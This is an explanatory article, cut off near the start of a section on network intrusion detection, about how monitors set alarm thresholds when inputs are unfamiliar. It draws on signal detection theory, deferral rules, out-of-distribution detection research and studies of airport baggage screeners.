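# Setting alarm thresholds for automated monitors that meet unfamiliar inputs

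## How a threshold trades misses against false alarms, and what unfamiliar inputs change

An automated monitor checks a stream of inputs or actions and flags those that may be harmful. Airport scanning software does this with suitcases, intrusion detectors with network traffic, and a growing number of programs with the outputs of AI systems. Most monitors give each input a score, which tends to be higher for harmful inputs than for harmless ones. They flag any input that scores above a threshold and let the rest pass. Whoever chooses the threshold has to trade missed threats against false alarms, because a lower threshold catches more threats but also flags more harmless inputs.

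The theory of how to trade misses against false alarms comes from electronics. Peterson, Birdsall and Fox (1954), in *The theory of signal detectability*, asked how an observer watching a varying voltage should decide whether its source is noise alone or a signal plus noise. Psychologists then used the theory to study perception. Swets, Dawes and Monahan (2000), in *Psychological Science Can Improve Diagnostic Decisions*, reviewed its uses in diagnosing cancer, predicting violence and inspecting aircraft wings. In all these fields, the numbers used to set a good threshold come largely from past cases with known answers. There are no such cases for an unfamiliar (out-of-distribution) input, which is one unlike the data that the monitor's makers used to train it or tune its threshold. The makers can still calculate a threshold, but several of the numbers they use will describe other kinds of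 input.

### Two overlapping distributions

Signal detection theory starts from the fact that evidence is noisy. Landy, in *Signal Detection Theory*, gives the example of someone on a foggy street who thinks they hear footsteps. The strength of the evidence varies from night to night, even when the truth (someone is there, or nobody is) stays the same. The scores of harmless and harmful inputs therefore form two overlapping distributions, with harmful inputs scoring higher on average. Swets and colleagues illustrate this with invented figures for glaucoma, in which normal eyes have pressures from 0 to 40 and diseased eyes from 10 to 50, so a reading between 10 and 40 can come from either.

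Better evidence shrinks the overlap but rarely removes it. CREATE's *Scurich SDT project Final Report* (2022), from a research centre at the University of Southern California, applies this to passenger screening and watch lists. However accurate the algorithm is, the scores of dangerous and harmless people will overlap, so someone must still choose a cut-off.

Any threshold produces four outcomes. A harmful input is a hit if the monitor flags it and a miss if the monitor lets it pass. A harmless input is a false alarm if flagged and a correct pass if not. Two rates, one for harmful inputs and one for harmless inputs, describe all four outcomes because each kind of input has only two possible outcomes.

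Sensitivity, written d′ ("d prime"), measures how far apart the two distributions lie:

d′ = (mean score of harmful inputs − mean score of harmless inputs) / standard deviation

The standard model assumes that the scores of harmless and harmful inputs follow normal curves with the same standard deviation. If scores are measured in standard deviations from the harmless mean, the harmless curve is centered at 0 and the harmful curve at d′. When d′ is 0, the score carries no information. When d′ is 2, a threshold halfway between the two means misses 16% of harmful inputs and flags 16% of harmless ones. Moving the threshold changes both rates but not d′, which measures the monitor's sensitivity. A higher hit rate can come from greater sensitivity or from flagging all inputs more readily, so the hit rate alone doesn't show whether a monitor has become better at telling harmful inputs from harmless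 ones.

The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve separates how well a monitor can discriminate from where its threshold is set. It plots the detection rate against the false alarm rate as the threshold moves from strict, at the lower left, to lenient, at the upper right. Swets and colleagues illustrate two points on such a curve with mammography. If radiologists act whenever the probability of cancer exceeds 5%, they might find 80 of every 100 cancers and falsely alarm 20 of every 100 healthy women. If they act at 2%, they might find 95 and falsely alarm 50. The lower threshold finds 15 more of every 100 cancers and alarms 30 more of every 100 healthy women, although the radiologists are no better at reading X-rays.

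A better scoring method raises the whole curve. The area under the curve is the usual summary of its height, and runs from 0.5 for random guessing to 1.0 for perfect separation. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen harmful input scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one.

### The threshold that costs least

Choosing a point on the curve requires two more facts, how common harm is and what each outcome is worth. The calculation compares the expected value of flagging with the expected value of passing. Flagging an input with score x gains the value of a hit if the input is harmful and incurs the cost of a false alarm if it is not. Passing it gains the value of a correct pass if it is harmless and incurs the cost of a miss if it is harmful. Flagging is therefore the better choice when

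P(harmful given x) / P(harmless given x) ≥ (value of correct pass + cost of false alarm) / (value of hit + cost of miss)

Bayes' rule splits the left side into two factors: the odds of harm before anyone saw the score, and the likelihood ratio. The likelihood ratio is the height of the harmful curve at x divided by the height of the harmless curve at x, so a ratio of 2 means that the score is twice as probable from a harmful input as from a harmless one. Moving the prior odds to the right gives the rule that Swets and colleagues credit to Peterson, Birdsall and Fox. Flag when the likelihood ratio exceeds

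β = [P(harmless) / P(harmful)] × [(value of correct pass + cost of false alarm) / (value of hit + cost of miss)]

The first bracket is the odds against harm, calculated from the base rate. If harm is rare, this bracket is large, and the monitor should raise an alarm only on strong evidence. The second bracket compares what is at stake when the input is harmless with what is at stake when it is harmful. If a miss would be catastrophic, this bracket is small and weak evidence is enough. Only the ratio of the stakes matters, and Swets and colleagues suggest that people who cannot assign values to the four outcomes separately estimate that ratio instead. β is the slope of the ROC curve at the best operating point.

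Landy points out that the two brackets pull baggage screeners in opposite directions, since bombs are very rare and missing one is disastrous. (Human screeners also handle rare threats badly, and their thresholds shift when few bags contain anything.) For the two normal curves described above, β converts into a threshold on the score itself:

threshold = d′/2 + (ln β)/d′

Suppose a monitor has d′ = 2, one input in 1,000 is harmful, and a miss is as bad as 100 false alarms. If correct decisions have no value beyond avoiding these errors, then β = 999 × 1/100, or about 10, and the threshold is 1 + 2.30/2, or about 2.15. At that threshold, the monitor flags 1.6% of harmless inputs and misses 56% of harmful ones.

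With these numbers, a threshold of 2.15 does better than any other, even though it misses more than half of all threats. Per million inputs, its misses and false alarms together are about as bad as 72,000 false alarms. The neutral threshold of 1.0, halfway between the curves, would catch 84% of the threats, but its total would be equivalent to about 174,000 false alarms, compared with 100,000 if the monitor were switched off. Even at 2.15, the great majority of alarms are false because harmless inputs are so numerous.

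The answer moves a long way when the assumptions do. These settings all use the same monitor, with d′ = 2:

| Share of inputs that are harmful | Cost of a miss, in false alarms | β | Best threshold | False alarm rate | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 100 | 1 | 1.0 | 16% | 16% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 100 | 10 | 2.15 | 1.6% | 56% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 100 | 100 | 3.3 | 0.05% | 90% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 100 | 1,000 | 4.45 | 0.0004% | 99% |
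| 1 in 1,000 | 10,000 | 0.1 | −0.15 | 56% | 1.6% |

An estimate that threats make up between one in a hundred and one in a hundred thousand inputs is effectively too imprecise to use for recommending a threshold.

### The same monitor meets something new

In this example, the threshold stays at 2.15 while two new kinds of input arrive. One is harmless but odd, such as a legitimate device that looks a little like a weapon on the scanner, and its scores centre on 1.5. The other is harmful but does not resemble earlier threats, and its scores centre on 0.5. Both sets of scores have the same spread as before. The monitor flags about 26% of the new harmless inputs, sixteen times its rate for ordinary harmless inputs, and misses about 95% of the new harmful ones.

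Catching half of the new threats requires lowering the threshold to 0.5, where the monitor also flags 31% of ordinary harmless inputs and 84% of the new harmless type. The new threats score lower, on average, than the new harmless inputs, so at every threshold the monitor flags a larger share of the new harmless inputs than of the new threats. If the formula is rerun for the new threat against ordinary traffic, with the same base rate and the same weights on misses and false alarms, the best threshold rises to about 4.85 because the separation is now only 0.5. At that threshold the monitor flags practically nothing. With those weights, a score that barely separates the new threat from ordinary traffic is not worth acting on at any threshold.

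*Removable Defects* (Qian, 2026), a theoretical paper on systems with deliberate blind spots, proves the extreme case. If a detector receives inputs only through a simplified view that does not distinguish a group of safe inputs from a group of fatal ones, it lets through the same share of each group. In the example, a new threat whose scores had exactly the distribution of ordinary traffic would pass 98.4% of the time, the same rate as ordinary traffic. Qian concludes that the detector's placement is what matters, because it needs access to some distinction that the simplified view has not destroyed.

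The example also uses the numbers 1.5 and 0.5, which nobody would know in practice. The calibration set, the labelled examples used to choose the threshold, contains no inputs of the new type, so the score distribution for that type is unknown, and so are its false alarm and miss rates.

The base rate is missing too. Past records show how often known threats occur but are little help with threats that have never occurred, and Qian argues that historical frequencies are especially misleading for rare, fatal events. A well-run system also intercepts dangerous cases before they do damage, so it stops producing the labelled catastrophes from which a detector could learn. Qian suggests that such examples must come from history, simulation or other people's failures.

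How much harm an error does is often uncertain as well. The judgment that a miss is as bad as "100 false alarms" was presumably based on an average over known kinds of harm, and a new kind may do far more damage or far less. The harm from a false alarm also varies, since stopping a strange suitcase for a second look does little harm but stopping a strange person may do more.

### Unfamiliar does not mean harmful

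Whether an input is unlike the training data is a separate question from whether it is harmful. An alarm that treated unfamiliarity as the sign of danger would therefore stop a harmless new model of hairdryer and miss a well-known weapon.

Such an alarm can still be worth having. If it worked perfectly, and a miss were as bad as 100 false alarms, flagging every unfamiliar input would be better than passing every one as long as more than about one in a hundred were harmful. The choice therefore depends on another base rate, the rate of harm among unfamiliar inputs, which in many settings is the number people know least about.

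It is also hard to measure how unfamiliar an input is. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) examines the popular approach of looking for signs of trouble inside a classifier trained on familiar categories. One family of methods checks whether the classifier is uncertain which label to give. Li and colleagues object that uncertainty about the label is different from the input being unfamiliar. A cat–dog classifier is uncertain about a blurred photograph that could show either animal, even though the picture is ordinary, and it can confidently label an airplane "dog" if the airplane has the features that separate dogs from cats.

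Another family of methods measures how far an input lies from the training data in the classifier's learned features, its internal representation of the input. But a classifier learns only the features it needs for its own task. Li and colleagues trained a network on airplanes, cats and trucks and then showed it dogs. The dogs overlapped heavily with the cats in the network's features, and a standard distance measure separated familiar from unfamiliar inputs with an area under the ROC curve of 0.537, barely better than chance.

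They also tested how much better methods could help. For four image models trained on a much larger and more varied collection of pictures, they built an "oracle", a simple classifier trained on examples of the unfamiliar images, which no real detector would have. Even the oracle could not fully separate familiar from unfamiliar images on the harder collections. Restricting the distance measure to the most useful features raised its score by more than ten percentage points on average, but the features that helped with one collection of unfamiliar images made detection worse on others. A designer would have to know in advance what the unfamiliar inputs will look like to pick the right features.

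Li and colleagues go on to call the whole approach misspecified, with no easy fix. That is a strong conclusion to draw from image classifiers, but the narrower point is hard to dispute. Low confidence doesn't reliably show that an input is unfamiliar, and unfamiliarity doesn't show that it is harmful, so a monitor that defers only when its classifier's confidence is low will miss some new threats.

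### Rules for setting the threshold anyway

The most direct approach is to keep the formula for β and guess the missing inputs. Swets and colleagues allow for this, since their rule applies when one knows the quantities "or is willing to estimate them". Writing the guesses down lets other people dispute them, which is harder when an engineer picks a threshold by feel and leaves the same guesses unstated. However, the table above shows that plausible base rates can lead to almost every possible threshold.

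Qian addresses this by relying less on the base rate. The expected loss from missed catastrophes is their frequency times the miss rate times the damage each one does. A designer can reduce the miss rate or cap the damage (with a spending limit, for instance) without knowing the frequency. Qian also treats the threshold as "an economic quantity, not an engineering constant", so someone has to change it when the stakes rise.

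Neyman and Pearson (1933), in *On the Problem of the most Efficient Tests of Statistical Hypotheses*, did not use base rates or how harmful each kind of error is. They did not hope to know whether each separate hypothesis is true, and looked for a rule of behaviour that would not be wrong too often in the long run. For a monitor, this means fixing the false alarm rate at a tolerable level and choosing the rule that detects the most at that rate. They proved that this rule flags inputs whose likelihood ratio exceeds a constant. It has the same form as the earlier rule, but the permitted false alarm rate now sets the constant.

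The method is appealing largely because it needs only a set of ordinary harmless examples to set a threshold on an existing score. In the worked example, limiting false alarms to 1% puts the threshold at 2.33. However, the 1% limit holds only for harmless inputs like those in the set. The new harmless type would trigger the alarm 20% of the time, and if it grew to a tenth of harmless traffic, the overall false alarm rate would nearly triple, to 2.9%.

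The threshold never guaranteed a limit on misses. Neyman and Pearson showed that the best rule against one alternative may not be the best against another. They also found cases where one rule is best against a whole range of alternatives, and the worked example is one of them. A single high cut-off is the best use of the score against any threat that scores above the harmless average with the same spread. That includes the new threat centred on 0.5, yet the cut-off catches only 3% of those cases. A threat that scored below the harmless average would call for a cut-off at the low end of the scale.

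Fixing the false alarm rate still requires a value judgement, because somebody has to choose the 1%. Neyman and Pearson recalled Laplace's problem of how many votes a court should need to convict, and asked whether it is worse to convict an innocent man or to acquit a guilty one. They wrote that mathematics could be used to control the two risks, but that the balance between them "must be left to the investigator".

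A more pessimistic approach, the minimax rule, is to choose the threshold whose worst case is least bad, as if an opponent would see the decision rule and then pick the state of the world that hurts most. Wald (1949), in *Statistical Decision Functions*, gave the rule a general foundation by applying the theory of two-person zero-sum games to statistical decisions, and proved that minimax solutions exist under rather weak conditions.

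Suppose only the base rate is unknown in the worked example. The minimax threshold, about −0.47, makes the expected loss the same for a harmless input as for a harmful one. At this threshold, the monitor misses 0.7% of harmful inputs and flags 68% of harmless ones. The advantage is that its expected loss doesn't depend on the base rate. But if the true rate is one in 1,000, that loss is more than nine times what the best threshold for that rate would give.

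The problem gets worse if the opponent may also choose the scores. A threat could then score below any threshold, and each miss counts as much as 100 false alarms. A monitor that flags everything never does worse than one false alarm per input, so the minimax choice is to flag everything. Qian calls this kind of survival trivially available, since a system that always escalates is safe from its own mistakes but gains nothing from its skill. To be useful, a minimax rule needs a limit on how far reality may depart from the model. Huber (1965), in *A Robust Version of the Probability Ratio Test*, set one by assuming that the true distributions lie in a neighbourhood of the ones in the model. *Robust hypothesis testing with a relative entropy tolerance* (2007) explains that ordinary tests can deteriorate quickly when reality departs only moderately from the model, and that Huber's solution is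 to clip the likelihood ratio. Values above a ceiling count as the ceiling and values below a floor count as the floor, so no single extreme observation can decide the result. This protection extends only as far as the neighbourhood. A slightly odd suitcase may fall inside it, but there is no particular reason to expect that a wholly new kind of weapon will.

All these rules force a choice between flagging and passing. Deferral adds a third response, in which the monitor hands the case to a person or a slower check. The standard rule for when to do so is Chow's, which Qian traces to work of 1957 and 1970. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) writes it out for two classes. Let p be the probability that the input is harmful, let any error cost 1, and let deferral cost c, which must be less than one half. Then:

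- flag if p > 1 − c
- defer if c ≤ p ≤ 1 − c
- pass if p < c

With c = 0.2, the monitor makes the decision itself only when its confidence is above 80%. If misses and false alarms carry different losses, the deferral band is no longer symmetric, but the monitor should still defer whenever deferring carries a smaller loss than the expected loss of the better guess.

In the worked example, suppose a deferral is a fifth as bad as a false alarm. The monitor should then pass inputs that score below about 1.35, flag those above about 5.15 and defer everything between. It defers 9% of the stream, and the share of threats that it passes outright drops from 56% to 26%. If the slower check never errs, the total harm per million inputs falls from the equivalent of about 72,000 false alarms to about 44,000. Almost no inputs reach the upper threshold, so in practice the monitor only separates inputs that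 pass from those that somebody should look at. Many real alarms work this way. Landy notes that a false alarm at the airport leads to a more careful search and an annoyed passenger.

Deferral helps much less with the new types. The monitor would still pass 80% of the new threats, and it would send 56% of the new harmless type for review. Chow's rule assumes that p is correct, but for an unfamiliar input p comes from curves that do not apply. *Multiple Reject Thresholds* shows that the rule stops being optimal once the estimated probabilities contain errors. The rule can fail completely on categories that were absent from training. *Plugin estimators for selective classification with out-of-distribution detection* (2023) gives one case where Chow's rule rejects every input and the best rule accepts them all, and another where the two are reversed.

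*Reject option models comprising out-of-distribution detection* (2023) offers a theoretical fix, an optimal rule under which the monitor defers when a weighted sum of the expected error and a ratio exceeds the penalty for deferring. The ratio is the probability of seeing the input among unfamiliar inputs divided by its probability among familiar ones. When no inputs are unfamiliar, the rule reduces to Chow's. But computing the ratio requires the distribution of the unfamiliar inputs, and weighting it requires knowing how common they are, and the original threshold was unreliable because this same information was missing.

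Deferring to a person can bring in evidence that the score leaves out. Swets and colleagues retell an old story about a statistical rule that gives Professor X an 84% chance of going to the cinema tomorrow. A clinician who knows that the professor has just broken a leg should overrule the rule. But such cases may be too rare to justify giving people a veto. The developers of the Violence Risk Appraisal Guide, a formula built on the records of more than 600 men from a maximum-security hospital in Canada, at first thought that clinicians might improve its predictions by adjusting them. They later decided that the adjustments made the predictions worse.

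## Airport baggage screening: why people miss rare and novel threats

An airport screener looks at an X-ray image for a few seconds, then clears the bag or sends it for a search. Experience, mostly with harmless bags, shapes the screener's threshold for sending a bag to be searched, and nobody sets it directly. Psychologists have measured this threshold for two decades, so baggage screening is an unusually well-documented case of a monitor looking for things that almost never appear. Software has begun to take over part of the job. Its makers and regulators give it a fixed threshold, but people still review its alarms.

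### The low-prevalence effect

In *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) asked volunteers to look for tools in crowded pictures of everyday objects. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, 16% when one in ten did, and 30% when one in a hundred did. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect, where "prevalence" means the base rate.

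In *Low target prevalence is a stubborn source of errors in visual search tasks*, Wolfe and colleagues (2007) also found this effect when volunteers searched X-ray images of packed bags for weapons. The volunteers missed 20% of the weapons when half of the bags held one, and 46% when 2% did. If their sensitivity stayed the same, their threshold for reporting a weapon rose by about three-quarters of a standard deviation.

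The formula for the best threshold would have moved it further than the volunteers did. Lowering the base rate from 50% to 2% multiplies the odds against harm by 49. For a monitor with d′ = 2 and unchanged stakes, that raises the best threshold by almost two standard deviations. The volunteers therefore moved in a sensible direction when targets became rare. But a threshold based only on the base rate does not reflect how much worse it is to miss a bomb than to miss a hammer in a laboratory experiment.

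Trained officers also miss more threats when threats are rare. Wolfe and colleagues (2013) tested 125 newly trained checkpoint officers in the United States on five blocks of simulated bags. In the first three blocks, at most 5% of bags contained a threat and the officers got no feedback. In the fourth, half of the bags contained one and the officers learned after each bag whether they had been right. In the fifth, threats were rare again. The officers detected threats better in the fourth and fifth blocks than in the first three. They also used a more lenient threshold in the fifth block than in the first three. The fifth block came immediately after the fourth, so the study doesn't show how long the benefit would last at a real checkpoint.

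### Whether the threshold really moves

A higher miss rate could come from a stricter threshold or from lower sensitivity. To separate the two, Caruso, Fox and colleagues (*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, 2026) pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications. Each compared searches in which about half of the images contained a target with searches in which 1–30% did. The shift in threshold was large (a standardised effect of 1.80), while the change in sensitivity was small (0.13) and not statistically significant. Professionals and novices did not differ reliably.

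The direction of that result is secure, but its size is less certain. Smaller studies reported larger shifts, a common sign of publication bias, and fewer than half of the roughly 140 eligible effects were reported with enough data to include.

The finding that sensitivity stayed the same also depends on how researchers measure it. Sterchi, Hättenschwiler and Schwaninger (2019), in *Detection measures for visual inspection of X-ray images of passenger baggage*, cite recent evidence that d′ is the wrong measure for this task and that a measure with a "slope" of 0.6 fits better. The slope is the spread of the scores for harmless bags divided by the spread for harmful ones, and d′ assumes that it is 1. If it is 0.6, d′ rises whenever people become stricter, even if they are no better at telling harmful bags from harmless ones. Cutting false alarms from 10% to 1% would add about 0.4 to d′. An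 unchanged d′ at low prevalence could therefore hide a loss of sensitivity. Such a loss is plausible because, according to *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* (2019), people look at fewer of the objects in each image as targets become rarer.

That observation fits the leading account of the effect, which has two thresholds. One is how much evidence a person needs before calling an object a weapon, and the other is how long the person searches before giving up. Rarity makes people demand more evidence and may also make them quit sooner.

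Fleck and Mitroff, in *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search* (2007), proposed an alternative explanation, that many misses happen because people press the wrong key. Twenty young adults looked for tools among toys, fruit, clothing and birds, pressing one key for "present" and another for "absent". Half of them could also press a third key to reverse their previous answer. Without that key, the miss rate rose from 10% to 19% to 31% as the share of displays with a tool fell from 50% to 10% to 2%. With it, the miss rates were 4%, 10% and 10%, and the differences were not statistically significant. After hundreds of displays without a tool, people apparently pressed "absent" by habit and then realised they had seen one.

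With ten people in each group, the test could have missed a real rise from 4% to 10%. The task also left little room for a change in judgement. False alarm rates were below 1% throughout, so a tool was hard to mistake for anything else once somebody had noticed it. In an X-ray image, by contrast, a dark shape is often ambiguous, and a chance to change the answer does not help a screener who has looked at a knife and taken it for part of the bag.

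Two other experiments suggest that haste doesn't fully explain why people miss rare targets. Wolfe and Van Wert (2010) put a target in 98% of simulated bags, according to the abstract reprinted in Schneier's *The Limits of Visual Inspection* (2010). False alarms rose, as they should if the threshold had dropped, but people did not answer "present" any faster, even though it was now the usual answer. Madhavan, Gonzalez and Brown (2013), in *The Impact of Target Base Rate on Training and Transfer of Learning*, had students click on a weapon if they saw one and otherwise let the image time out after four seconds, so there was no "absent" key to press too early. During training, students still found only 57% of weapons when 20% of bags contained one, against 75% when half did. The second group had also practised on more weapons, so learning may explain some of the gap. Hasty slips probably matter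 most when targets are easy to recognise, and a stricter threshold when they are not.

### Threats that almost never appear, or never have

A particular type of threat can be rare even where threats in general are not. Mitroff and Biggs (2014), in *The ultra-rare-item effect*, studied this with data from Airport Scanner, a smartphone game in which players search simulated X-rays of luggage for forbidden items. The game supplied millions of trials, which laboratories can't easily do, and studying an item that appears once in a thousand bags requires an enormous number of bags.

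Players had to look out for 78 types of item, 30 of which each appeared less than 0.15% of the time. *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, from the Association for Psychological Science, reports that players found those 30 types only 27% of the time, compared with 92% for types that appeared more than 1% of the time. Detection rose with the logarithm of an item's frequency, which accounted for about 92% of the variation between types. Rare items may also have been harder to see, and people playing on a phone have less at stake than a screener. Still, the pattern suggests that people keep a separate expectation for each type of threat, rather than one threshold for all threats, and need stronger evidence to report types they hardly ever meet.

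The curve gives no figure for a threat that has never appeared, because zero has no logarithm, but it suggests that detection would be poor. The players were also looking for 78 types on a known list, an advantage that a screener facing a new weapon lacks. But new threats often resemble old ones. Madhavan and colleagues cite a 2004 experiment by McCarley and others in which people practised on some knives and then searched for different ones. Their hit rate fell by only about 4%.

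Madhavan and colleagues tested a larger change by switching to a new category of weapon after training. Students who had trained on bags that always contained a weapon found more of the new weapons than students who had trained at lower rates. But they also flagged 42% of harmless bags, compared with 2% for students who had trained when 20% of bags contained a weapon. In a further experiment, every group saw the same number of weapons in training, and the advantage in hits disappeared while the extra false alarms remained. The extra hits had probably come from practice with more examples, and the lower threshold for flagging a bag had mainly produced false alarms.

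### Planting fictional threats

Airports try to correct the screener's threshold with threat image projection. Software inserts a stored X-ray image of a weapon or bomb into the image of a real passenger's bag, then notifies the screener that the threat was fictional. *Effects of false alarms and miscues of decision support systems* (Huegli, Chavaillaz and colleagues, 2025) puts the prevalence of threats at about 2–4%, counting both these inserted images and covert tests with real objects.

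A prevalence of one in fifty is still low by laboratory standards. Most of the low-prevalence conditions that Caruso and colleagues collected had targets in 2–5% of images, and people missed many of those targets. Projection therefore raises prevalence from near zero to a level at which the low-prevalence effect is already strong, but it should still help. If the logarithmic curve from the game holds for checkpoints, each tenfold increase in frequency adds the same amount to the detection rate, and going from one bag in a million to one in fifty is more than four tenfold increases.

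Projection software has the right answer only for the threats it has inserted, so its feedback concentrates on hits and misses. Caruso and colleagues found that feedback after every image makes the low-prevalence effect worse, probably because almost all of it confirms that an empty image was empty. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* (2025) reports that misleading people about their errors also reduces the effect, which fits the idea that people set their threshold by how common they believe threats are.

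Other remedies have a mixed record. Wolfe and colleagues (2007) tried seven, including pairs of searchers and enforced slower responses. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* notes that only bursts of frequent targets with feedback raised detection, and they also raised false alarms. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (2026) found that inserting extra trials into the search helped. In breast screening, however, *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* (2016) found that inserted test cases did not improve sensitivity over having two people read each image. Planted targets can change how readily people flag something, but there is less reason to expect them to improve people's ability to see targets.

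Projection also produces miss rates, which ordinary screening cannot because a missed weapon leaves no record. These rates are useful only if authorities collect the results. GAO (2016), the audit office of the US Congress, recommended that the Transportation Security Administration gather complete data on its tests of X-ray operators and analyse the data nationally.

Every projected image, however, comes from a library of known threats. Projection can make guns, knives and familiar bomb designs appear more often, but threats outside the library still never appear. A good score on projected threats is therefore weak evidence that a screener will detect new ones. If people really do adjust to each type of threat separately, practicing heavily on the library could even draw their attention away from everything else.

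*Improved X-ray baggage screening sensitivity with ‘targetless’ search training* (2021) describes a way to train screeners without a library of known threats. Novices learned 14 categories of permitted items instead of weapons, so that they would search by ruling out what was safe. In four experiments, they searched simulated bags effectively this way. The method suits unpredictable threats better, but screeners who use it will flag anything unfamiliar, including harmless objects that fit none of the 14 categories.

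### Who sets the machine's threshold

Scanners have long included software that recognises explosives by their material. Newer programs, which the industry calls automated prohibited items detection systems, recognise guns, knives and other objects by shape. *Report on Commercial AI Systems* (2023), from CASRA, a Swiss research centre for aviation security, surveyed ten companies that sell these systems. The companies that disclosed figures reported detection rates above 80%, and often above 90%, for almost all types of item. Their reported false alarm rates ranged from almost 0% to 10%. Each company used its own test items, so the figures are not comparable.

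Airports do not normally choose these rates. American regulators certify explosives detectors by running a standard set of bags through them and recording the probabilities of detection and false alarm. The National Research Council's *Configuration Management and Performance Verification of Explosives-Detection Systems* (1998) describes this procedure. In Europe, laboratories test equipment against performance standards shared by the EU and the European Civil Aviation Conference (ECAC), an intergovernmental body. According to ECAC's *Common Evaluation Process (CEP) of security equipment*, national authorities then decide whether to approve it. The US Transportation Security Administration joined ECAC's evaluation programme in June 2025.

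The public can see that a standard exists, but generally not the rates it requires. European rules on metal detectors, for example, leave the detailed requirements to a separate decision. Secrecy makes the threshold harder for an attacker to exploit, but it also keeps passengers from disputing the balance between misses and false alarms.

A test result covers only the configuration tested. ECAC (2026), for example, lists a Smiths Detection scanner under Standard 1 for prohibited items, together with two numbered versions of its detection algorithm and the tray models used with it. Tying the result to a specific configuration protects the threshold from casual tampering, but it also slows the response to a new threat because the existing result does not cover a retrained algorithm.

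Regulators can make screening equipment change faster. The European Commission (2023) amended its rules on detection software and other equipment, citing changes in threats as well as technology. The rules also set a deadline of 1 October 2025 for upgrading algorithms that detect chemicals, and the Commission revisited that deadline in a later amending act. Someone therefore has to identify a new threat and write it into a requirement before certified machines will screen for it.

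### Items outside the machine's library

CASRA says the programs compare a bag with known data. Most companies said they need hundreds, if not thousands, of images to train a program to detect one type of item. An object unlike those in the images may still set off an alarm if it happens to share some features with them, as when a program mistakes a metal bag support for a knife. But the companies' average false alarm rate was below 5%, so at least 95% of new weapons that score like ordinary luggage would pass without an alarm.

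Many programs raise a "dark alarm" when part of a bag is too dense for the X-rays to show what is inside. This safeguard is a form of deferral that does not depend on recognizing a threat. But it responds to density, so it flags harmless dense objects and does not flag an unfamiliar object that shows up clearly in the image.

The human findings apply only partly to automated monitors. A program doesn't get bored, and it applies the same threshold to every bag until someone retunes it. But an engineer would recreate the low-prevalence effect by choosing the threshold that gives the fewest total errors on a checkpoint's own records, where nearly every bag is harmless. Those records would also list missed weapons as harmless bags, because nobody found them.

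The ultra-rare-item effect has a closer counterpart in automated detection, since a program that needs hundreds of examples of a threat type will probably do badly on types for which it has only a handful. Some companies create more examples by merging images of threats into images of harmless bags, as threat image projection does. Both methods can make a known threat common in training, but neither can supply a threat that nobody has thought of.

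### The people who review the alarms

Human thresholds still matter wherever a screener can dismiss the machine's alarm. Huegli and colleagues reviewed earlier studies of the "cry wolf" effect, in which operators start to ignore alarms altogether after many false ones. They also tested professional screeners on realistic X-ray images with a simulated explosives detector. The detector correctly marked 75% of the bombs, and every group also saw 32 wrong alarms. These were all on harmless bags for one group, all on bags with a gun or knife elsewhere in the image for another, and split evenly between the two for a third.

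Screeners who saw misplaced alarms missed about 8 percentage points more of the knives. Screeners in every group found at least 90% of the bombs, and the groups' false alarm rates did not differ reliably. The misplaced alarms apparently drew screeners' attention to the wrong part of the bag without making them stricter or more lenient overall. Screeners could miss an unfamiliar weapon in the same way if a false alarm marks something beside it.

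The experiment probably understates the cry-wolf effect because 48 of its 80 alarms were correct, whereas almost all explosives alarms at a checkpoint are false. Huegli and colleagues recommend sending every bag that triggers an alarm to a second search instead of letting the screener decide. Current multi-view explosives detectors flag 6–20% of harmless bags, which is why some countries still let screeners dismiss alarms on screen. Better scanners that flag 5% or fewer would make the recommendation more practical by reducing the number of unnecessary searches.

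The form of the alarm can also matter. Zhou (2026), in *Human–AI Collaboration in Automated X-Ray Screening*, gave 18 students a simulated aid for subway screening. When the aid was right 90% of the time, students had a d′ of 1.87 with graded warnings, worse than the aid's own 2.56. They did slightly better than the aid alone when it showed a plain "danger" or "safe". These numbers are rough because only six students used the aid at each level of reliability. The students with the most reliable aid also gave their highest trust ratings to a version that hid the images it judged safe.

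Airports can now buy something similar. Bielby (2026) reports in *Smiths Detection’s automated prohibited items detector gains ECAC certification* that the company's software has been approved for "alarm-only" screening. Operators no longer review images routinely and look only at bags that need intervention, according to World Border Congress' *Smiths Detection Secures ECAC Certification for AI‑Driven Cabin Baggage Screening*.

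When operators see only the bags that software has flagged, the prevalence of forbidden items among those bags is higher. Suppose that one bag in 100 contains a forbidden item, and that the software flags 90% of those bags and 5% of the rest. About 15% of the bags that reach an operator then contain a forbidden item, instead of 1%. Laboratory evidence suggests that operators should miss fewer of the flagged items as a result. But if a new kind of weapon sets off no alarm, no operator will look at the bag's image.

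## Network intrusion detection: why most alarms are false when attacks are rare

Almost all network traffic is harmless, like airport baggage, but there is vastly more of it. People can't look at every record, so an intrusion detection system reads the traffic or the computers' logs and raises an alarm (usually called an alert) when something looks like an attack. Analysts triage the alerts, closing each one or passing it on for investigation. Larger organisations employ these analysts in a security operations centre.

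### Known attacks and departures from normal

Axelsson (2000), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, describes two strategies. In signature detection, someone writes a pattern in advance for what an attack looks like. In anomaly detection, the system learns what is usual for a user or a computer and treats everything else as suspect. Signatures find known attacks quickly, but they need constant updating and do badly on attacks that nobody has described. Anomaly detection exists largely to catch those attacks.

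In early tests for DARPA, the US defence research agency, Lincoln Laboratory found that signature systems had much lower detection rates on previously unknown attacks. Old attacks can also be unfamiliar to a detector. *ML Defender (aRGus NDR)* (2026) describes a test of Suricata, a widely used detector, on recorded traffic from a 2011 botnet (a network of hijacked computers). The test exposed a gap in the current rules, but it was unclear whether the relevant rules had been retired or had never been written.

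A signature either matches or doesn't, so it has no score on which to set a threshold. Broadening the signature has much the same effect as lowering a threshold, because it catches more variants of an attack but also more harmless activity. *Ruling the Unruly* (2025) found that rules written to match a general characteristic, in the hope of wider coverage, add significantly to analysts' workload. *Evolution of Log-Based Detection Rules in Public Repositories* (2026) reports that rules still dominate in practice, despite a long line of research on learned detectors.

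### Two harmful records in 100,000

Axelsson asked how often an alarm would be right. Bayes' rule gives the answer, which is the precision:

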